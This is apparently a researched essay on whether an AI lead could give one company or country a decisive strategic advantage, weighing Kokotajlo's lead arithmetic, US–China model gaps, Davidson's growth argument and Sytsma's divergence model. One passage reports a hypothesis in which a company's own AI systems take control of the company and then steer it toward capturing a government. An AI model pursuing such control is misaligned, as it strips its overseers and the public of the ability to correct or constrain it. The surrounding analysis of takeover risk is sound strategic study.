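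The second premise is that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. If technology advances ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as thirty did before. At a hundred times the speed, the same change takes less than four months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a similar premise, which it calls "a century in a decade". If the progress made from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into a decade, a three-year lead would be like having a 1955 military, with jet aircraft, radar and atomic bombs, against one from 1925.

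The third premise is that technology projects often lead by 0.3 to 3 years, and that an AI project could keep such a lead for a few years. Many people object that to keep its lead, the project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project either publishes the ideas it discovers, so that everyone can use them, or hoards them for itself. The project with the most hoarded ideas is ahead of every other project, even if the rest of the world discovers far more.

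He expected hoarding discoveries to work because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still finished its own bomb four years later. He also thought an AI company would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept paying. Britain failed to keep its textile machines at home, but he thought one company would leak far less than a whole economy.

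Rivals could still pool their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that did pool its research would also count as a project, so it might gain the decisive advantage itself.

In Christiano's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the best of them is a year ahead. Spies, sales and leaks then cut its lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, the range he gave, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would equal at least thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast, which is in the upper half of his range.

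Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more, based on judgement rather than calculation. The 30% figure falls within the range of 5% to nearly 40% given by the count of past leads.

### Germany in 1910

One critic objected that a state moved back in time would lose the trade it relied on. Germany in 1939 imported fuel and other supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided in the amounts or quality its army needed, so its tanks would have won battles only until they ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed and then used the industry there. The critic answered that Germany lacked the reserves to do this, and that the steel and fuel industries of 1910 could not have kept its army running. Kokotajlo conceded that the critic might be right.

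The objection also applies to a leader that stays in its own time. A country thirty years ahead of everyone else would have suppliers thirty years behind it, so it would have to make its most advanced materials and parts itself.

Economic output is another reason for doubt. By Maddison's estimates, the United States produced only about 60% as much in 1945 as the whole world had in 1913. American aircraft and atomic bombs would have terrified the armies of 1913, but the Americans would still have had to occupy the world with a smaller economy than their opponents'. Chess ratings measure the chance of winning, which is only the first of the five steps to control.

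The kind of lead matters as well. In 1880 Britain was decades ahead of Germany in industry but had the weaker army. In 1991 the coalition quickly beat Iraq with weapons that Aschenbrenner estimated were ahead by a similar margin. So the premise that a thirty-year lead is decisive is much more plausible for a lead in the weapons armies already have than for one in industry or research.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

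Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, still defended the first two premises, but the third was mistaken. He had confused an idea lead (the number of discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks) with a clock-time lead (the time the follower needs to catch up). If everyone innovates ten times faster, an idea lead of the same size closes in a tenth of the time, so the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead.

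Suppose that the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources and discovers the other 10% itself. The follower uses the same public ideas and discovers slightly fewer of its own. The table shows the leader's position before progress speeds up and after three years at ten times the speed.

| | Before | After three years at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Public ideas per year | 90 | 900 |
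| Leader's own ideas per year | 10 | 100 |
| Follower's own ideas per year | 9 | 90 |
| Idea lead | 300 | 330 |
| Clock-time lead | 3 years | 4 months |
| Lead needed for a decisive advantage | 30 years | 3 years |

In the fast period, the leader has more hoarded ideas than it started with, but its lead in time is only about a ninth as long. It has roughly a tenth of the lead it needs in both the slow and fast periods, so the faster pace has barely helped it. The 2019 argument appeared to work because it compared a three-year lead from the slow period with the three-year lead needed in the fast one.

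To still be three years ahead at the end of this example, the leader would have to discover about 980 ideas a year itself, more than all the public ones. So when progress speeds up, a leader keeps the same lead in years only if it makes most of its progress on its own.

Kokotajlo illustrated the difference with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind at full speed. This is the case where every project shares nothing. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance between the cars grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

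In the 2014 reading group, KatjaGrace made a closely related point about Bostrom's "crossover", the moment after which an AI system's own work drives most of its improvement. Before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. After it, the leader might keep its lead because it makes most of its own progress.

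Bostrom gave an example in which a six-month lead is enough. Two projects each take nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and another three to reach superintelligence, and one of them starts six months earlier. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before the follower even reaches the crossover. The lead stays at six months, but by the end the two systems differ vastly in ability.

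### What survives

Kokotajlo came to think that his corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely companies and countries share in AI progress, the more a general speed-up shortens the leader's lead. He did not give a new probability, but he still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely with AI than in the past, mainly because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. He also said a leader could lengthen its lead by attracting talent and investment, gaining more data as more people use its product, and lobbying for rules that hold its rivals back.

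Progress could also be concentrated. He thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

The same kind of arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose the world discovers 1,000 ideas a year, ten times the old rate, and the company hoards its 300 while everyone shares the other 700. If the company starts 300 ideas ahead, it needs six years to build a three-year lead. At a hundred times the old rate, when a lead of 0.3 years is enough, it would need about seven months. Both times would be shorter if each new idea also sped up the company's research, though growth models differ widely on how strong that effect is. But the company would have to keep 30% of the world's research secret for the whole period.

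A reader of the review distinguished an overwhelming lead in one important ability from a lead across many. The corrected model counts all ideas equally, so it could miss a single discovery, such as the atomic bomb, that matters more than thousands of others.

Christiano also agreed with more of the argument than Kokotajlo had expected. In a remark quoted in Kokotajlo's review, he said it was quite possible that one great power would gain a technological lead large enough to win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. He disagreed about smaller groups such as companies.

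Christiano had explained part of this view in 2014, arguing that a company that came to dominate the economy would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He allowed for an exception if the importance of different resources changed very suddenly. If AI research went from a small part of the economy to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. If the change were slow, or if people saw it coming, governments and competitors would have time to act.

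Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones from within. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", usually after the company's own AI systems had taken control of the company. This is consistent with Cortés's use of the Tlaxcaltecs. But such a company would rely more on politics than on being months ahead, so his reply does little to support the argument about time.

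### Gaps between the first country and the second

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared six technology races of the twentieth century in which the two superpowers came first and second.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
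| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The gaps are approximate, and the one for the hydrogen bomb excludes a simpler device that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Three of the six gaps are at least three years long, the lead Kokotajlo's argument requires if progress is ten times as fast. Five are longer than the 0.3 years it requires if progress is a hundred times as fast. So leads of the length Kokotajlo had in mind were common between rivals spending heavily to catch up, often with the help of spies.

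However, all six races took place at the mid-twentieth century's pace of progress. If progress had been ten times faster and the leads in ideas had stayed the same, the longest gap would have been six months and the median about two. Bostrom thought surveillance and globalisation might shorten typical gaps further. But he also thought a rival that had chosen the wrong approach might need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely.

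### American and Chinese models

Most estimates put the American lead in AI at under a year. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best model on this index was always American, and Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the best models in April 2026. The British government's testers found that the gap for open models, which anyone can download and run, had narrowed from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

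In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some people thought the gap had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the newest American models in tests of front-end coding, about a month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 was ahead of Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests in Moonshot's own results. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the lead as 3%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how long it takes to gain 3%.

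Epoch's index can show the difference between a lead in points and a lead in time. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from an American think tank, estimates from Epoch's chart that the best Chinese models were about nine points behind the American ones in November 2025. They scored about 145, which an American model had passed in April, so they were about seven months behind. According to Epoch AI, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points since January 2026, which amounts to only four months. The two comparisons cover different groups of models, but they suggest that a similar gap now takes less time to close. SCSP gives Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 158, which at these rates would put Kimi K3 between two and a half and four months behind.

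These gaps are surprisingly short given how much more the American companies spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 44 million exchanges with its models. SCSP reports an allegation that MiniMax, one of the four, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. This weakens Kokotajlo's claim that leaks would not speed up, because a company that sells access to its model lets rivals start copying it immediately. SCSP notes that test scores alone are not enough to tell such copying from real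 Chinese engineering gains.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. Both parts matter for predicting the gap, and the American government is now trying to cut off the second. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could reach nine months.

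### The leading American companies

The gaps between the leading American companies are smaller. In Epoch's index, Google's best model of late 2025 scored 154, OpenAI's 152 and Anthropic's 150, and the margins of error overlapped. The companies released all three within about three weeks.

These figures cover only models that the companies have released, so they might understate the lead of a company that had stopped publishing, as in Kokotajlo's scenario. A result from October 2026 gives some evidence about the companies' unreleased work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI released an AI-made refutation on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own the same month, using an algorithm that one of its internal models had found on 16 October without human input.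 The two companies seem to have been at most weeks apart on this problem. If rivals rediscover a secret idea that quickly, keeping it secret gives little advantage. But this was one famous problem in mathematics, and a company could be further ahead in an area that nobody else is working on.

### What six months is worth

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a leader m months ahead has a model that can do tasks 2^(m/3.6) times as long as the follower's can. A six-month lead is a factor of about 3.2, so if the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks, the follower's can do tasks of about eight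 and a half hours.

The table compares this factor with the number of years each lead would be worth under Kokotajlo's scaling rule, where thirty years is enough.

| Clock-time lead | Years at 10 times the speed | Years at 100 times the speed | Factor in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.4 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 3 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 5 | 50 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 7.5 | 75 | 5.7 |

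If progress were ten times faster, no lead in the table would come close to thirty years of progress at the original pace. If it were a hundred times faster, a four-month lead would be enough, but only if the lead did not shrink as progress sped up. If research became ten times faster and the leader stayed ahead by the same number of ideas, an eight-month lead would shrink to about three and a half weeks.

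The factor of 3.2 is weak evidence about military power. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and nobody knows how much stronger an army becomes when its AI can do tasks three times as long. A follower may also be able to split a 27-hour task into shorter ones that its own AI can do.

The gap looks larger in tests of hacking, which come closer to warfare. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On a chess-like scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success, Kimi K3 trails them by about 450 and 530 points. By Kokotajlo's standard for countries, either lead would be enough for a 90% chance of victory. But ten attempts are very few, and the simulated network had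 no defenders. The ratings also measure how well each model does on the same task, not the chance that one would beat the other.

A new weapon also has to reach the battlefield before the lead runs out. The United States had too few trained crews for its atomic bombs in early 1948, and the coalition against Iraq needed more than five months just to deploy. A leader that designed a decisive weapon on the first day of a six-month lead would have to build it, train people to use it and win the war in about the time the coalition took to deploy. AI might speed up some of this work, but it would probably speed up factories and ships less than research. Software is the main exception, because a company can copy it onto thousands of computers in a day.

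## Whether an AI economic lead would widen or erode

A country whose AI lead was too short to win a war might still gain control more slowly. If AI made its economy grow faster than everyone else's, its lead would widen without it having to attack anyone. Tom Davidson, who researches the economics of AI, explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he calls his conclusions tentative. Industrial Britain is a counterexample, since other countries copied its machines and two of them outgrew it. An AI lead would end differently only if growth worked differently. Davidson thinks it might after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work, once robots can do the physical work too.

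### Why accelerating growth favours the larger economy

In recent decades economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. Countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. American output is about eight times Britain's, and if both economies grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times Britain's in a century.

A country can already use its output to build more machines, and with AGI and capable robots it could also build artificial workers. Those workers would produce more output, which could be used to build more of them, so the growth rate would rise as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

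He illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant that sets how fast growth is for a given output. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is always k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. For example, if k is 0.0003 and countries A and B start with outputs of 100 and 50, A initially grows at 3% a year and B at 1.5%.

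| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 10 | 143 | 59 | 71% |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 78% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 92% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 99% |

The equation makes A's output infinite four months after the last row, so it must stop describing a real economy before then. Davidson's argument requires only that growth become very fast. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, published by Forethought, he imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which is a 14-year lead at 3% growth. If both countries then follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

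The leader stays the same amount of time ahead while the gap in output widens. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. A shorter lead needs faster growth to have the same effect. A country six months ahead would need its output to double every 26 days to be seven doublings ahead. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in weeks, at the limits of technology.

The historical evidence that larger economies grow faster is mixed. China's economy was far larger than Britain's in 1820, but over the next fifty years it shrank while Britain's nearly tripled. However, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that among regions cut off from one another since the last ice age, the larger ones had more advanced technology by 1500. Eurasia was ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia, and Tasmania was near the bottom. So size may matter a lot between societies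 that share no technology, but countries today share a great deal of it.

### Trade and the need for half of world output

If two countries trade extensively, their growth depends more on the size of their combined economy than on the size of each. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world alone, the countries producing the other 75% could keep trading with one another, and in Davidson's equation they would grow three times as fast. A country or trading bloc can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output.

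The United States might try to reach half of world output by demanding a larger share of the gains from trade. Davidson doubts this would work, because a country with 25% of world output loses more from a breakdown in trade than all other countries combined. He also notes that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

The United States and its allies together already account for slightly more than half of world output. Davidson's rough shares are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which add up to 50.5%. Without Canada the bloc would fall below half. Even if every member stayed, a lead of 50.5 to 49.5 equals only about eight months of growth at 3% a year.

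### Did Britain's share rise eightfold?

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly exceed half of world output on its own, and he cites Britain as a precedent. He writes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

Davidson multiplies the odds (the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's) by eight, because multiplying a 25% share by eight would give 200%. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would become 8:3, and the American share would be 8/11, or 73%. China's ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a share of two-thirds. This method is sound, and for a country with as small a share as Britain had, the share and the odds rise by nearly the same factor.

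The weak point is Davidson's eightfold rise in Britain's share, which a footnote bases on an increase from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Maddison's figures roughly agree, but 1500 is about two and a half centuries before the Industrial Revolution began, and a later starting date gives a much smaller rise.

| Starting date | Rise in Britain's share by 1870 | American share after a similar rise in its odds |
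|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8.0 times | 73% |
| 1600 | 5.0 times | 62% |
| 1700 | 3.1 times | 51% |
| 1820 | 1.7 times | 37% |

If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's tripled, about what Britain achieved from 1700 to 1870, the United States would produce exactly half of world output, the level a country has to exceed before it can outgrow the others. Broadberry notes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's data for the years before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation", so the threefold figure is rough.

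The British and American numbers are also not directly comparable. Maddison adjusted for price differences between countries, and on that basis the American share today is nearer 15% than 25%. An eightfold rise in the odds would take a 15% share to 59%, and a threefold rise would take it to 35%. Davidson's argument requires half of all output, so it can't rest on manufacturing alone, where Britain's share rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880.

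The United States might still reach half of world output, since AI might raise its share by more than industry raised Britain's. To get there, its output would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's. If the rest of the world followed the same path six months behind, that would happen only when output was tripling every six months. A longer lead, or successfully keeping AGI from other countries, would make it much easier.

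### Whether the leader could do without its suppliers

A leader with more than half of world output might still be unable to grow on its own. The equation treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs thousands of different things, and no country makes them all. Advanced chips are the standard example. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and if trade stopped, the United States would have to work out for itself what ASML knows before it could build more of those machines.

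Davidson finds this objection unconvincing. Even if a sudden halt to trade cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, he argues, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also separate from its suppliers gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that let it outgrow the others. If output were doubling every few weeks, separating might slow the leader's growth for only a few weeks.

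The argument depends on the halt hurting both sides equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and the rest of the world has 40%. If the leader's output falls to a third and everyone else's falls to a half, each side ends up with 20% of the original world output. The rest of the world would probably have more kinds of suppliers because it contains many more countries, but it would lack the leader's AI. If that AI could reinvent ASML's machines in a few weeks, the leader would recover first.

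### Copying

Davidson takes diffusion most seriously. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose makers copied and improved on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its model o1, it published a graph showing how performance rose with computing time, which made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Physical products can also spread technology, since a country that sells robots abroad can hardly stop a buyer from taking one apart.

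A government could restrict such sales, but individual companies would have strong reasons to make them. When an American company sells technology to a German one, both gain. The rest of the world also learns something about how to make the technology, but neither company has to take that into account. To limit this spread, the United States would have to forbid many profitable deals or charge foreigners for the knowledge they picked up. Davidson thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort, and that many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies for the sake of dominance.

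He also describes how production might spread abroad even if only American companies had AGI. Their systems would need factories, raw materials and people to do manual work, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might therefore show German workers how to make robots in German factories. Those robots would build the next generation there, and so on. If several American companies were competing to sell the same advice, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. An American company with no competitors could charge far more, and might eventually buy the factories.

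Copying might become harder if a superintelligence designed the machines, because human engineers might be unable to understand them, or might understand them only after they were obsolete. But a follower whose own AI was a few months behind could use it to study the machines. The difficulty of copying would therefore protect the lead only if the follower were kept from having a comparable AI at all.

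Davidson sees two situations in which a leader might try to block diffusion. A small group that had seized power in the United States and was using obedient AIs to run the government might set out to outgrow the world and forbid any trade that got in the way. Or the United States and its allies might exclude authoritarian countries, extending their existing controls on exports of AI chips. He thinks the second is more likely. He calls the basic argument "pretty strong" but does not know whether it still holds once diffusion is taken into account.

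Britain's bans on exporting machinery probably delayed its rivals by some years, and even a few years could be decisive in Davidson's scenario. But Britain was trying to control a few machines and a few thousand artisans, while a leader in AI might be selling its product to most of the world.

### If one group can do it, so can another

People might refuse to join a bloc that could outgrow the rest of the world if they foresaw that a smaller group within it could later do the same to them. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of output. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and the process can repeat.

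He suggests they might take it anyway, either by accepting the risk, as people who stage coups do, or by using AI to make promises that nobody could later break. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and in a single country the government could stop any group from breaking away.

The government would be no help to the American-led bloc, the only group he names that already has half of world output. The United States would have 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percentage points, slightly less than all the other members together. It could outgrow the rest if it kept just one of the larger allies on its side, so every other member would have reason to worry about being left out.

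### Making the lead permanent

Even a country that outgrew everyone else might not stay ahead. Davidson points out that growth would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the countries behind could then catch up. A leader might prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have a far larger economy than any country confined to the planet.

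Davidson is unsure whether a country could claim a larger share of space than its share of world output. A country with 60% of output might get only 60% of the solar system, particularly if other countries understood what was at stake. In that case, expanding into space would preserve an existing lead but not create one. But a country that already had 90% of output could claim 90% of the resources in space and keep its position after technology stopped advancing.

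He also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, which he finds plausible but unlikely. Its main problem would be getting enough factories and machines, since the world has about $400 trillion worth. Suppose a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI bought $1 trillion worth and had nine months before its rivals caught up. Its stock would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that such equipment would take about a year to double just after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later thought the chances somewhat better, because better software might greatly improve AI before the company started to build.

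### A model of the gap between leader and follower

In a February 2026 RAND report, Sytsma built a model in which diffusion counteracts the forces that widen a lead. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when those forces outweigh diffusion.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with gaps between them in technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the blocs are level. The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gains on all three measures. After the head start fades, the gaps change each year as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

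x′ = βz − ax

z′ = ρx − bz − τ × max(z − h, 0)

h′ = μy − ch

The constants a, b and c are the rates at which each gap closes by itself as the follower imitates and invests. If a is 0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. The other constants widen the gaps or limit them:

- β is learning by doing. Wider use of AI produces experience and data that improve it.
- ρ is the effect of better AI on how widely people use it.
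- μ is reinvestment. The leader spends part of its extra income, y, on hardware.
- τ slows deployment when the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants to use. Learning then depends on h instead of z.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if a × b is greater than β × ρ, meaning that imitation and saturation work faster than the loop in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI. Sytsma gives illustrative values for both cases. With a and b at 0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1, a × b is 0.0625 and β × ρ is 0.005, so the gaps shrink. With a and b at 0.2 and both β and ρ at 0.9, a × b is 0.04 and β × ρ is 0.81, so even a small lead grows.

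Hardware shortages slow this loop but can create another. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, it can use more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. The shortage then hurts the follower more, because the follower has less money to spend on hardware.

The technology gap can also widen independently of the other two. If better AI does better AI research, a is negative, and the leader's advantage in technology helps it advance further. This is usually called an intelligence explosion, and in Sytsma's model the gaps grow whenever a is negative.

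### How often the gap reached a hundredfold

Nobody knows the values of most of these constants, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The table shows the results after 20 years and groups the runs that reached a hundredfold income gap by cause.

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps tending to close | 844 | 21% |
| Gaps tending to widen, income gap under a hundredfold | 1,132 | 28% |
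| Hundredfold gap, with an intelligence explosion | 1,942 | 49% |
| Hundredfold gap, from reinvestment in hardware | 80 | 2% |
| Hundredfold gap, from deployment and learning | 2 | 0.05% |

The leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. Britain's output per person had reached only 13.5 times Africa's by 2001. In the runs where the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

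The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, although Sytsma notes that some runs took only three. Without one, it was about 14.5 years. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap only from about 42% to 60%. A lead of a few months could therefore be enough if the feedback were strong, but even a two-year lead could disappear if it were weak.

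The main result, that about half of all runs ended in a hundredfold gap, depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for a, from 0.30 (fast imitation) to −0.50 (a rapid intelligence explosion). Five-eighths of that range is negative, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have diverged whatever the other constants were. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% (82) of the other 1,500 or so.

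We can therefore learn little from Sytsma's model about how likely a decisive economic advantage is unless we already know whether AI progress will speed up further AI progress. The most extreme value of a comes from assuming that AI makes software research four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The technology gap then doubles in about 17 months. If AI only doubled the pace of research, a would be −0.175 and the gap would take four years to double. If imitation took away all of the speed-up, there would be no explosion in the leader's favour, even if AI were improving rapidly everywhere.

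### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's supply of chips and uses other measures to slow its research and infrastructure building. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how many of the runs that had been heading for a hundredfold gap avoided it within the 20 years.

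| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial by the follower worked well against a lead based on hardware and poorly against one based on self-improving AI. It worked better the earlier it began. In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial that began early avoided a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time. Sytsma found that weak measures taken early generally worked better than strong ones taken late.

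Some of the difference between the two columns comes from how Sytsma represented the policies. Strong denial changed a by only 0.06, which was too little to stop most of the explosions because a could be as low as −0.50. A policy that hurt the leader's research more would have done better. It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The United States, which leads in most measures of AI, now restricts China's access to chips. China has some leverage, and it restricted exports of rare-earth metals in 2025, but it cannot cut off the United States' chips as the United States can cut off China's.

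The follower could also try to win on deployment. Sytsma argues that DeepSeek's success showed only that the technology gap could close, and that gaps in deployment and infrastructure might remain. This could favour China, which has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale. Ding's argument about how widely countries use a general-purpose technology leads to a similar conclusion. But in the simulations, deployment and hardware rarely produced a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion.

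### From income to control

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task, so a shortage of people never limits output. If some work still needs humans, a gap in AI use has a smaller effect on income. Sytsma found that a decisive economic advantage was still possible in that case, but its timing and size changed. The model also keeps its constants fixed for 20 years, although imitation might become faster as the gap grew and left more to copy. It has no third countries and no explicit trade in goods, so it leaves out the coalitions that are central to Davidson's argument.

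Sytsma's equations use income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a hundredfold American lead in income per person would be about a 25-fold lead in total output. That would still be far larger than any lead Britain had over a rival great power.

Neither Davidson nor Sytsma says such a lead would be enough for control, and Davidson sets aside the possibility that rivals would use force to prevent it. At market exchange rates, the American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia, which has nuclear weapons.

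## Where AI leads resemble the precedents and where they differ

Of the five leads in the historical count, only American military superiority since 1991 faced nuclear-armed rivals from the start. If the United States led the world in AI today, it would face eight other nuclear-armed states. But it would have a technology that could do the planning, the research and some of the labour of a conquest, which rifles, cotton mills and atomic bombs could not. The nuclear weapons of other states make control less likely and AI's abilities make it more likely, and they affect different steps between a lead and control.

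### Winning a war against nuclear-armed rivals

The best-known case for a large first-mover advantage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It calls superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which in theory equals the work of a million researchers. They suppose this would speed up progress only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

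They describe two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps by using a cyberweapon to destroy a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also find its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down their missiles, and then do as it liked with those rivals. Only a strategic monopoly comes close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes a race to superintelligence, also concludes that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined nuclear deterrence and arrived as a sudden leap.

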